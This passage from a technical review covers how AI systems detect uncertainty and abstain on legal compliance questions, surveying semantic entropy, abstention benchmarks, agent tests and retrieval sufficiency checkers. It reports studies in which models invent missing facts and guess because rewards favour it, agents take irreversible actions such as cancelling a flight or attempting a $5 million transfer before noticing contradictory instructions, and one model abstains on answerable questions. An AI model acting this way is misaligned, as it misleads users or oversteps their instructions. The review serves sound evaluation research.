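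1. The system generates five answers, with some randomness.
2. A second model checks each pair of answers. If each answer implies the other, they go in the same group.
3. The system calculates the share *p* of the answers in each group and adds up −*p* log *p* over the groups.

In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?*, a small model gave the answer "D" to a multiple-choice question, with a token entropy of 0, so its token probabilities indicated complete certainty. The correct answer was B. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, which form four groups with shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The semantic entropy is

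−(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 1.92 bits

Five identical answers would have an entropy of 0, so the detector would rightly treat this answer as much less reliable.

A user can also ask the model how confident it is. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 17 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 39 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 53 for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024.

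A *probe* is a small classifier that a developer trains on the model's internal values, using answers labelled right or wrong, to predict whether an answer is right. (Developers also train probes to detect rule violations, which is a different task.) In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.92 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy. But a probe requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals, and a company that has only single-domain answers to label would not know whether its probe works on joint questions.

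### Mistakes that repeat

Semantic entropy did badly on TruthfulQA because models learn common misconceptions from their training data and repeat them. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an answer a *self-consistent error* if it is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), which summarises the results, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for other errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance.

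We should expect this from the definition of entropy, which is 0, its lowest possible value, when all the samples agree. A self-consistent error can therefore tie with a correct answer but never have higher entropy than one. AUROC counts a tie as half, so for these errors it cannot be above 0.5, however many samples the system draws.

More than 68% of the confident errors examined in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) persisted when the model answered ten more times. Agreement among the answers had an AUROC of 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another. The spread of probability over alternative tokens did somewhat better, at 0.686 and 0.732. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, so checking agreement among repeated answers may work less well for reasoning models, which companies are most likely to use for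 legal questions.

Uncovered interactions seem likely to cause this kind of error, although nobody appears to have tested this. In the two-domain example, a model that adds up the duties will answer "eight documents" every time, whether the correct number is five, eight or ten. A model that has learned the cybersecurity shortcut but not the exclusion of medical devices could answer "yes" to the heart monitor's manufacturer in all five samples.

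### AbstentionBench

The standard test of abstention is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Abstentions included "I don't know", requests for clarification, and partial answers that pointed out the problem.

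The questions are unanswerable for six kinds of reason, several of which also occur in compliance. Some questions omit a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks about a dose per kilogram. A question about the heart monitor could similarly omit its device class. Others have no agreed answer, like a question about unsettled law, or have an answer that changed after the model was trained. The remaining kinds are false premises, subjective questions and unclear intentions. None of the six is an uncovered interaction, which has a correct answer that the model has not learned. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which uses part of the benchmark, notes that the benchmark divides questions into only two classes, answerable and unanswerable.

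Performance ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger versions of Llama were hardly better than smaller ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The extra training increased accuracy on answerable questions but reduced abstention on unanswerable ones by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are strongest. The models often invented the missing information. Sometimes their reasoning included expressions of doubt, but they still gave a definite answer.

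Raising one reasoning model's thinking limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

One likely reason models guess instead of abstaining is the reward used in training. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 5% chance of being right is then worth 0.05 points on average, so guessing is always better than abstaining.

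Changing the reward can make a model abstain more often, but teaching it when to abstain is difficult. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, found that rewarding abstention mainly helped when the prompt also included an instruction to abstain. Before the usual training in mathematics, they instead trained a model to judge which of two solutions to the same problem had more reliable reasoning. This raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by 2.2 points and its abstention F1 score by 5.6 points. The F1 score combines the share of abstentions that were appropriate with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

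Their results also suggest that reasoning training does not always make abstention worse. Standard training lowered the base model's F1 from 70.2 to 64.7 when the prompt asked for abstention where appropriate, but raised it from 54.2 to 60.8 when the prompt did not.

### Models from 2026

Most of the models in AbstentionBench are now old, but some newer ones have similar problems. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that seven reasoning models tended to do worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while writing at least as much reasoning. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests models on instructions for robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning levels. Across six models, abstention was most common when the object in the instruction was missing (41.3%) and least common when the instruction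 could refer to more than one object (2.6%).

The newest models differ widely in how often they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions, each about a finding from a paper on the Arctic. The models used high reasoning effort and could choose "I abstain from answering". When the correct answer was among the options, GPT-5.6 Terra never abstained, while GPT-6 Astra abstained in 63% of its responses.

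The researchers then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. Ideally, abstention would have risen sharply, but it rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the change was statistically significant for only two of the eight models. The benchmark counts every abstention as a mistake when the correct answer is present, which seems harsh because a model that doesn't know an obscure finding is right to abstain. Such gaps in knowledge may also partly explain why abstention rose so little, since removing an answer that the model could not identify gives it no new reason to abstain.

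*EarthRecord* (2026) tests models that answer questions about satellite images and can use software tools. Each model made three attempts at twelve questions that did not have enough evidence for an answer. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of their 36 attempts, which is much better than the older results would suggest. But some abstained on many questions that they could have answered. GPT-6 Astra abstained on 38.8% of attempts at one type of answerable question, usually after only two or three tool calls and mostly without looking at an image. It abstained all three times on 25 of these questions, although Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time.

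This may still be a reasonable trade if errors are expensive. On the questions that required a map, Astra abstained 58.5% of the time, and 98.0% of the answers it gave were correct. GPT-6 Sol abstained only 8.1% of the time, and 77.9% of its answers were correct. Astra therefore gave a wrong answer in about 0.8% of all attempts at these questions, compared with 20.3% for Sol. With the costs from the earlier example of Chow's rule, 50 for a wrong answer and 1 for a review, the average cost per attempt would be about 1.0 for Astra and 10.2 for Sol.

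### Announcing what a wrong answer costs

A company that uses somebody else's model cannot change how the model was trained, but it can state rewards and penalties in the prompt. *I-CALM* tests a prompt that contains a request for the model's confidence, a scoring rule and five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". In the main experiment, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4.

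If the probability of a correct answer is *p*, answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) points on average. This is more than 0.4 only if *p* is above 70%, so a model that maximised its points would answer only when it was more than 70% confident.

After each "I don't know", the researchers made the model give its best guess to check whether it had withheld a wrong answer. With the I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its correct ones. It answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Without the prompt, it answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of those answers were wrong.

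Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved the quality of abstention by an average of 28.7% across three models, compared with the best alternative at the same rate of answering. They measured quality as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of correct answers withheld. Quality improved by 78% for Llama 3 8B and 16% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini, which did better when the researchers rejected its least confident answers.

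More worryingly, GPT-5 mini responded too little to extreme payoffs. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should raise the required confidence from 70% to 99.4%, yet about 42% of the answers it gave were wrong under either penalty. Raising the reward for "I don't know" to 40 points had more effect, cutting this share to 28.5%. But at that reward the best strategy is never to answer, and the model still gave about two thirds of its correct answers. Telling an AI compliance adviser that mistakes could lead to a large fine may therefore have little effect, and a company would do better to measure the error rate and set its own threshold.

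All of these questions had short, verifiable answers. Zong and colleagues leave for later work questions that require several steps or several claims, as most cross-domain questions do.

### Agents that act too early

An AI system that can take actions may need to stop partway through a task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. Each pair has one task in which the agent should act and a version with one change that means it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score 0, and acting at random cannot score above 25% on average.

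The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act, but only 59.1% of those in which they should abstain.

Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool, with an average score of 67%, much worse with contradictory instructions (33%), and worst with conflicting evidence (28%). They abstained correctly in only 41% of cases with contradictory instructions. Of these results, the ones for contradictory instructions are probably the closest to a conflict between two laws, although the contradictions were in the user's request and required no legal knowledge to recognise.

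Agents were no more careful with tasks that involved changing something than with tasks that only required a report. Some cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account lacked the money. An agent would make a similar mistake if it submitted an export declaration before checking whether the heart monitor's encryption required a licence, and apologising afterwards would not reverse the submission.

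### Missing legal authority

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports the most direct legal experiment. It uses CaseHOLD, a dataset of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, but the statement of that case's *holding*, the legal point that the court decided, has been removed. The model has to identify the missing statement among five options.

Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 test items, he replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. The replacements resembled the correct holdings about as much as CaseHOLD's own wrong options do.

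He tested six generative models, which write their answers, and four *decision models*, which return a probability for each option. The company TypeSafe released the first decision model, Jev, in September 2026.

| Model | Type | Accuracy on the original task | Chose a holding when none was correct | Abstained when one was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
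| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
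| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

A model's accuracy on the original task was a poor predictor of whether it would decline to answer. pplx-decider and Gemini were equally accurate, but when none of the holdings was correct, pplx-decider chose one much more often than Gemini did.

Jev made this mistake least often, but largely because it abstained more often overall. It abstained on 69.9% of the items without a correct holding and 26.2% of those with one, a difference of about 44 percentage points. Gemini's difference was 58 points, so it was better at distinguishing the two kinds of item. The advantage of decision models is that a user can set a threshold on the probability of "none", which had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89, depending on the model.

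Stated confidence was less useful. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence averaged 91% for the holdings it chose when none was correct. Rejecting answers below 90% confidence reduced these errors considerably, but a user would need labelled examples to find such a threshold.

### The agreement gate

Demir also tried accepting a generative model's answer only when a decision model chose the same option. Otherwise, the item goes to a person. He tested this *agreement gate* with Gemini and pplx-decider on 3,720 items:

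| Result, as a share of all items | Gemini alone | With the agreement gate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary review (the correct holding was present) | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Correct outcome | 78.5% | 78.0% |

The gate halves the number of wrong citations and adds only about 1% to the price of running the models. For every 1,000 items, it prevents 90 wrong citations and causes 97 unnecessary reviews, so it is worthwhile if a wrong citation costs more than about 1.1 times as much as an unnecessary review. If a wrong citation costs five times as much, the gate reduces the total cost per 100 items from the equivalent of 95 unnecessary reviews to about 60. When a wrong citation cost ten times as much, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less.

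The workload is larger than the table shows, because the table counts only unnecessary reviews. About 31% of the items had no correct holding. Even if every remaining wrong citation came from these items, the system would still have recognised or flagged 22% of all items as having no correct holding, and someone would then have to look for the missing authority. Adding the unnecessary reviews brings the total to at least 35% of items, compared with about 23% for Gemini alone. In ordinary legal work, the correct authority may be missing more or less often than in this test.

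Like semantic entropy, an agreement gate also cannot catch a mistake that both models make. In one item, all six generative models chose the same wrong holding, while three of the four decision models correctly chose "none". Two models trained on similar public texts could both lack the rule that connects two laws, and the gate would accept their shared answer.

### What these results mean for compliance

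The generative models in Demir's test ran at their lowest reasoning setting above none, except GPT-4o-mini, which has no such setting. More reasoning might have helped, but AbstentionBench and the robot tests give reasons to doubt it, and in the Arctic test models responded little to a missing answer even at high effort. A company would need to test the setting it intends to use.

The court opinions may also have been in the models' training data. Given only a case's citation, Gemini chose the right holding 74.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Replacing the names and citations with invented ones reduced the models' accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so they did not depend on recognising the case. But Demir acknowledges that this cannot show whether the passages were in the training data.

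More importantly, a missing holding is different from an uncovered interaction. The CaseHOLD test removes the correct answer from the list and explicitly offers "none" as an alternative. The manufacturer's question about the cybersecurity shortcut need not be missing anything. The correct answer is "no", but a system that has learned all the laws separately could have every relevant rule available and still fail to connect them. A model might do well at noticing missing authority and badly at connecting rules, or vice versa.

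### An experiment on uncovered interactions

To test a model directly on an interaction between laws that is missing from its training data, researchers would first have to know that it is missing. They could invent two bodies of law and a rule that connects them, then train an open model on cases under each law but none under both. Or they could use real laws and a model whose training data is public, and search that data for documents that discuss both laws. Invented laws would give researchers more control, but tests with real laws would better show how a commercial AI adviser behaves.

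They would then need four versions of each question, as similar as possible:

- one that involves only the first law
- one that involves only the second
- one in which both apply and the duties add up
- one in which both apply and the combination changes the answer

The first two versions test whether the model can apply each law separately. If it cannot, an abstention on the joint question may only mean that it does not know one of the laws. The third version tests whether the system flags harmless combinations as often as those that change the answer.

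Specialists in both fields would have to agree on the correct answers, and the researchers would have to exclude questions on which the law is unsettled. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers could require its best guess, as in *I-CALM*, to find out whether the answer would have been wrong. They would also need to run each question several times and at several reasoning levels.

Researchers need about 385 independent questions to estimate an error rate of around 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Ten rewordings of the same interaction would not count as ten independent questions, because a model that lacks the connecting rule will probably get them all wrong. The set would therefore have to include many interactions of different kinds, such as overrides, exceptions and conflicts.

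Finally, test questions should be worded the way people ask them. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks show models at their best, because lawyers have already selected the relevant facts and put them in order. They focus mainly on people who go to court without a lawyer, but engineers who write to a compliance adviser may also leave out facts or bury them in irrelevant detail. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 study in which models filled in missing details without saying so and answered 41.1% of the time. If an engineer forgets to mention that the heart monitor is a medical device, a model that assumes it is an ordinary consumer product will not consider the interaction. Researchers should therefore test both a complete version of each question and one that omits the decisive fact, and count a request for that fact as a correct response to the second.

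## Experiments on checking whether retrieved rules cover a question

A company can rarely inspect the data that trained its language model, but it chooses the documents that its compliance adviser searches. In *retrieval*, the system fetches passages from these documents and gives them to the model along with the question. For the question about the cybersecurity shortcut, the company can check whether the documents include the provision that excludes medical devices from the Cyber Resilience Act. The system still has to work out that it should look for this provision.

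### Is the question close to anything in the collection?

Retrieval systems often convert questions and passages into embeddings and return the passages closest to the question. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) points out that such a search always returns the closest passages, even when the answer isn't in the collection. A developer can add a threshold so that the system flags a question if even the closest passage is too far away.

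This should work for a question about fishing quotas, but it is much less useful when the topic is familiar. Chen and colleagues tried separating answerable from unanswerable questions by counting how many of a question's words appeared in a passage. On the same scale as AUROC, the score was 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but only 0.573 when people had written them about that passage. Embeddings capture more than shared words, but they probably have a similar weakness. The manufacturer's question about the shortcut will be close to several passages on devices and cybersecurity, even if none of them mentions the exclusion.

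### Are the passages enough for an answer?

A stricter check tests whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in it. A system can apply this definition to new questions because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 test cases.

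Retrieval can make models less likely to abstain when they should. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected, because the passages answer some of the questions. But the models also gave wrong answers to many questions that the passages didn't contain enough information to answer. Models newer than these, which date from 2024, may behave differently.

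A plausible answer can also be wrong. Joren and colleagues deliberately count a context as sufficient even if its information is incorrect. If a collection still contains an old deadline for the AI Act's high-risk rules, the context is sufficient for a question about the deadline, and the adviser will give the wrong date. The check could similarly pass for a question about the shortcut if the system fetches the rule that creates it and the conditions for using it, because "Yes, if the heart monitor meets these conditions" looks like a plausible answer.

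Passages that support a wrong answer seem more dangerous than passages with no answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small models told to abstain answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but 13.6% to 74.3% of questions when a fluent passage supported a wrong answer. Of the answers given with misleading passages, 63% repeated the false name planted in the passage and 3% were correct. The shortcut provision is real law, not a planted falsehood, but it could mislead a model in the same way.

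Passages can also narrow down the answer without settling it, and *CLADE* (2026) studies how this leads models to guess. For example, a passage might explain that an AI medical device is high-risk if it needs a notified body, but not which devices need one.

Chen and colleagues told 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions that had insufficient evidence. These rates are far above 3%, perhaps because many of the documents for those questions were on topic and named the right people or places.

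Chen and colleagues then built a separate checker, RINSE, which runs before the model answers and adds up three scores. These measure whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage contains what looks like an answer, and whether a small language model's internal values suggest that the passages are sufficient when read together. RINSE ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence in 83.7% of pairs, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model that they asked directly. The comparison is a little unfair to the commercial model because it gave only yes-or-no labels, so two items in a pair could tie, and ties counted as half.

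RINSE was less impressive as a filter in front of the 12 models. With it, they still answered an average of 51.1% of insufficient cases, down from 63.6%, while the share of sufficient cases they answered fell from 86.1% to 78.3%. If a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as a needless review, the filter is worthwhile once more than about 1.2% of questions lack sufficient evidence, assuming that every answer it prevents in those cases would have been wrong.

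A checker that lists the missing information would be more helpful to a lawyer. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, describe a system called CERTIFY that does this:

1. A language model breaks the question into *requirements*, the facts needed for an answer.
2. The system searches for each requirement separately and checks that the passages it finds concern the right person or thing.
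3. It combines the facts with rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and repeats this until no new facts follow.
4. If the answer follows, the system gives it along with a smallest set of passages that supports it. Otherwise, it abstains and names the unmet requirements.

For the shortcut, the requirements might be that the heart monitor falls within the Cyber Resilience Act and that it meets the conditions. If the system finds only the conditions, it should report that it could not establish whether the Act applies.

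Zhang and Sun tested CERTIFY on general-knowledge questions and on versions made unanswerable by deleting a deciding fact from the collection. When CERTIFY abstained on a version whose missing fact could be traced, it named that fact 87.6% of the time. Its answers were correct 80.0% of the time when the model read only the supporting passages, compared with 56.7% when it read everything retrieved. CERTIFY only matched a commercial model at judging whether the same evidence was sufficient, so its main advantages are that it gives an explanation and saves a model call.

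CERTIFY's decisions are guaranteed to be sound only if the retrieval, the requirements and the links between requirements and passages are correct. In the standard version, the language model lists the requirements from the question alone, so it must identify a possible interaction before CERTIFY can check whether the rule for it was retrieved. For example, a model that has not learned that the Cyber Resilience Act excludes some products may never list "falls within the Act" as a requirement, and CERTIFY would then certify the wrong answer.

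### Has the system fetched every rule that a retrieved rule cites?

A system can find some of the missing requirements by following citations between legal provisions. The AI Act's shortcut cites the Cyber Resilience Act, so a system that follows this citation could reach the exclusion of medical devices even if the language model missed it. A set of rules has *citation closure* if it includes every rule that its members cite, directly or through other rules.

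Ju and Lee (2026), in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, tested how well retrieval systems find the set of provisions needed to answer a question. They used 12 Korean documents, mainly on research funding, ranging from statutes to a practitioner's manual. Of their 231 questions, 56 came from a funding agency's official FAQ and a language model wrote the other 175. Fixed rules defined which provisions each answer needed. For example, any question involving a penalty also needed the provisions on settling accounts and disqualifying spending.

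Their system, RefWalk, starts from a graph in which each article is a node and each citation is a link. A program extracts the links from standard legal phrases such as "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree". To answer a question, RefWalk does the following:

1. A language model identifies the topic and any conditions, such as the type of institution or the amount of money.
2. The system finds 50 candidate articles by embedding, then adds articles one citation away from the best ten, at 70% of the original article's score.
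3. A second model ranks the candidates using three versions of the question: the original, the topic and conditions alone, and both together. RefWalk keeps each article's best rank of the three.
4. The answering model has to attach every claim to a particular rule.

Ju and Lee compared the ten highest-ranked articles with those of other systems:

| System | Average share of the needed rules found | Questions with every needed rule found |
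|---|---|---|
| RefWalk | 63.8% | 45.9% |
| Embeddings with reranking | 57.9% | 39.0% |
| PIKE-RAG | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Splitting the question into parts | 50.8% | 33.8% |
| LightRAG | 45.3% | 32.5% |
| HippoRAG-2 | 42.6% | 29.9% |
| Word matching (BM25) | 34.8% | 25.5% |

Adding the citation links to embeddings with reranking raised the share of fully covered questions from 39.0% to 43.3%, so the links account for more than half of RefWalk's advantage over that baseline. RefWalk found every needed rule for 89.6% of the questions in the easiest group, where most questions needed a single rule, but for only 20.0% in the second-hardest group and 10.5% in the hardest.

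The answer key may make these results look somewhat worse than they are. Four practitioners checked 60 of the questions. For 20% of these, at least two of them thought the key included unnecessary rules. They did not agree on a missing rule for any question.

These results give little evidence about questions that span several laws. The 231 questions needed 3.65 references on average, but the references for each question came from an average of only 1.39 documents. About 27% of the questions (63) needed two or more documents, averaging about 2.4 each. Among the 56 questions from the official list, only seven cited more than one document.

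Even those documents usually belong to the same domain. Most of the collection consists of one statute on research funding and the decree, notices and manual that implement it. A question may need both the statute and the decree, but the same specialist would know both. The tax law is a separate domain, but only nine of the 175 generated questions centred on it. The study therefore mainly tests whether systems can follow references from a statute down to the rules that implement it. Systems that often fail at this are unlikely to do better at following references from device law to export control.

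RefWalk also ranks rules without flagging the ones it failed to find. A developer could add a flag by listing every citation in the retrieved rules and checking which cited rules are missing. But following every citation, including those in the newly added rules, might bring in far too much. In the Korean graph, 654 nodes across all 12 documents belong to a single citation network, so starting from one of them could lead to hundreds of others. The system would need a way to select the references that matter, for instance by always fetching the provision that defines which products a law applies to.

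Citations also run in one direction. Article 4a of the AI Act affects how the GDPR's rules on health data apply to bias testing. But the GDPR dates from 2016, years before the AI Act, so a system that starts from the GDPR's original text and follows its references will never reach Article 4a. The system must also look up which later rules cite the ones it has retrieved.

Ju and Lee consider a false citation worse than a missing one, because a missing citation merely makes the answer incomplete. This may be true of a list of duties, but missing an exception can make the answer wrong. If the adviser misses the exclusion of medical devices, its answer about the shortcut changes from "no" to "yes".

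### Rule graphs and formal encodings

Links in a *rule graph* can record not only citations but also that one rule defines a term in another, implements it, or overrides it. However, simple links between pairs of rules don't record how conditions combine. Zhang and Sun prove that a system given only these links cannot distinguish "A and B together lead to C" from "either A or B leads to C".

This matters for Article 6(1) of the AI Act, which requires two conditions together. A graph might link "medical device" to "high-risk" and "needs a notified body" to "high-risk". Someone who read these links as alternatives would wrongly classify a plain Class I device as high-risk. A *formal encoding* avoids this by writing the rule as a logical statement:

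medical device AND needs a notified body → high-risk

Exceptions are harder. The rule for the shortcut could be:

within the Cyber Resilience Act AND meets the conditions → shortcut available

The encoding must then add that a product is not within the Act if it is a medical device. CERTIFY's notation has a place for facts that rule out a conclusion, but Zhang and Sun left it empty in both versions they tested. Adding a passage therefore can't make a sufficient set insufficient, although contradictory values can still stop CERTIFY from answering. In law, however, an exception in a newly fetched passage often reverses the conclusion.

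Someone also has to translate the law into these statements. In *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2025) note that an earlier method of matching documents against graphs of rules was easy to interpret but worked poorly with varied wording, ambiguous legal phrases and new regulations. They add that programs that check logical constraints cannot fully handle arguments that depend on context or qualitative judgment. For example, logic alone cannot determine whether using health data is "strictly necessary" to detect bias. They instead train language models to judge whether a contract clause satisfies a GDPR requirement, and arrange claims and evidence in a tree so that people can trace the reasoning. This makes gaps easier to find within the GDPR, but the method does not connect the GDPR to other laws.

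### Device law and export control

A system can also look for missing links between whole domains. Suppose the manufacturer asks whether it may send the heart monitor to a hospital abroad. The system lists the domains that the question involves, including device law and, because of the encryption, export control. It then searches for a provision or guidance that connects the two. If it finds one, it gives that document to the model. If not, it flags the question and names the pair. This method could accept a new combination of domains if official guidance already explains it, whereas combinatorial coverage counts past cases.

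If the search finds no connection between the two laws, the flag may be a false alarm, because the laws may apply side by side and the manufacturer would only have to satisfy each of them. Legislators rarely state that two laws are unrelated, so the lack of a link is weak evidence of a problem. A company could have lawyers review each pair once and record the ones that apply side by side, so that the system stops flagging them.

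But such a record could hide an interaction that arises from the facts. Suppose device law gives the manufacturer ten days to correct a dangerous fault, the correction is a software update with new encryption, and the export licence takes 30 days (both time limits are invented). The manufacturer could easily follow either law on its own but cannot comply with both for monitors abroad. Neither law refers to the other, so following citations would not reveal the conflict. It would be safer to record that the laws apply side by side only for a particular kind of question, such as an ordinary shipment, and to keep flagging others, such as urgent updates.

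The opposite mistake is to treat a pair as covered because some document links it. The MDCG's guidance connects device law and the AI Act, but it does not answer every question about them. After finding a link, the system still needs to check whether the document is enough to answer the question.

### Cases with missing facts

Even a complete set of rules may not decide a case if the user leaves out a fact. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who accepts ChatGPT's terms and conditions. Most models would probably find the consent valid, but a child under 13 in the EU needs consent from a parent or guardian.

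ContextLens divides a regulation into its scope, special conditions, common provisions and general principles. For the GDPR, it asks a language model about each article separately and allows the answer "not sure". For the AI Act, it uses questions based on a compliance checker and allows "none of the above". Fixed rules then combine the answers, giving the four parts priority in the order listed above. The system returns a verdict and a list of the provisions for which facts seem to be missing.

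Li and colleagues tested this on 600 AI Act cases and 628 GDPR cases. On the AI Act, it raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 71.2% to 88.1%. On the GDPR, accuracy fell slightly for GPT-4o mini and more for the reasoning models. GPT-5 dropped from 87.6% to 81.9%, not much better than the 76% it would have got by always answering "prohibited".

One error involved a case in which Microsoft had told users about a privacy policy update. The benchmark's label was "permitted". Gemini 2.5 Flash found that the users had not consented and could not determine whether a contract justified the processing. Because it could not confirm any legal basis, the fixed rules gave the verdict "prohibited". In practice, the adviser should have asked about the contract.

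ContextLens found missing facts in 98% to 100% of the cases, with an average of about five to seven per case. This may be accurate, since short descriptions leave out a lot, but reviewers cannot use a flag that appears on almost every case to decide which ones to check. Flags for individual provisions can be more informative. For the GDPR's article on legal grounds, GPT-4o mini flagged a missing fact in 68.6% of the cases it judged wrongly and 39.9% of those it judged correctly. If used to detect errors, this flag would have an AUROC of about 0.64 with GPT-4o mini and 0.49 with Llama 3.1 8B.

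A more useful check would request only facts that could change the answer. The system could work out the verdict for each possible value of a missing fact and request the fact only if the verdicts differ. For the heart monitor, it would request the device class to decide whether the AI model is high-risk, but not for questions where every class leads to the same answer. ContextLens does not address cross-domain interactions, because Li and colleagues explicitly leave out conflicts between regulations. A fact that makes no difference under either law alone could still matter when both apply.

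### Comparison with model-based detectors

The checks in this section examine the documents, while confidence scores and semantic entropy depend on the model's answer. They are likely to miss different problems:

| Problem | Likely to notice it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The collection contains nothing on export control | A search for links between domains | Citation closure, if no retrieved rule cites export control |
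| The system fetched the shortcut but not the limits of the Cyber Resilience Act | Citation closure | Closeness to the collection, the model's confidence |
| Two laws interact only through the facts | A search for links between domains, unless someone has recorded the pair as independent | Citation closure |
| The user left out the device class | Questions about each provision, as in ContextLens | Closeness to the collection, citation closure |
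| The model has every rule but does not connect them | Semantic entropy, if repeated answers differ | All checks on the documents |

The table is mostly inference, but Chen and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They used a dataset of invented news stories, so the models could not have learned the facts in training. Four methods that examine a generated answer, including semantic entropy, scored 0.503 to 0.520 at recognising sufficient evidence, while RINSE scored 0.773. A new legal provision is like the invented news because the model can know it only from the passages. However, the answer-based methods used a model with just 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better.

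Answering only when the retrieved documents are sufficient would discard many correct answers. In Joren and colleagues' tests, leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context, mostly by using what they had learned in training or by guessing. In compliance, such answers may be less valuable because the company cannot point to a source. Joren and colleagues also combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence. With Gemma 27B, this improved accuracy on one dataset by over 10% at some answer rates, but made no difference on another.

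Combining checks helps less if they miss the same things. The same language model might list the requirements, identify the domains and write the answer. If it fails to link export control to a heart monitor, it will leave that domain off the list and then answer confidently without it. Ju and Lee's citation links are less vulnerable to this because a program extracts them from the text using fixed patterns. Lawyers could write a fixed list of product features that trigger each domain, so that the word "encryption" always adds export control, even if the model would have omitted it.

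## Audits of compliance classifiers when the rule or the domain changes

A *compliance classifier* is a model that reads a rule and a case and judges whether the case breaks the rule. Researchers have audited such classifiers by changing the rule or moving to another domain. These audits did not test novelty detectors or require the classifiers to flag unfamiliar questions. They matter here because a verdict that does not depend on the supplied rule cannot show that the rule does not apply to the case. If an adviser would approve the heart monitor's cybersecurity shortcut whatever provision it received, its approval is no evidence that the provision applies to medical devices.

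### Changing the rule but not the case

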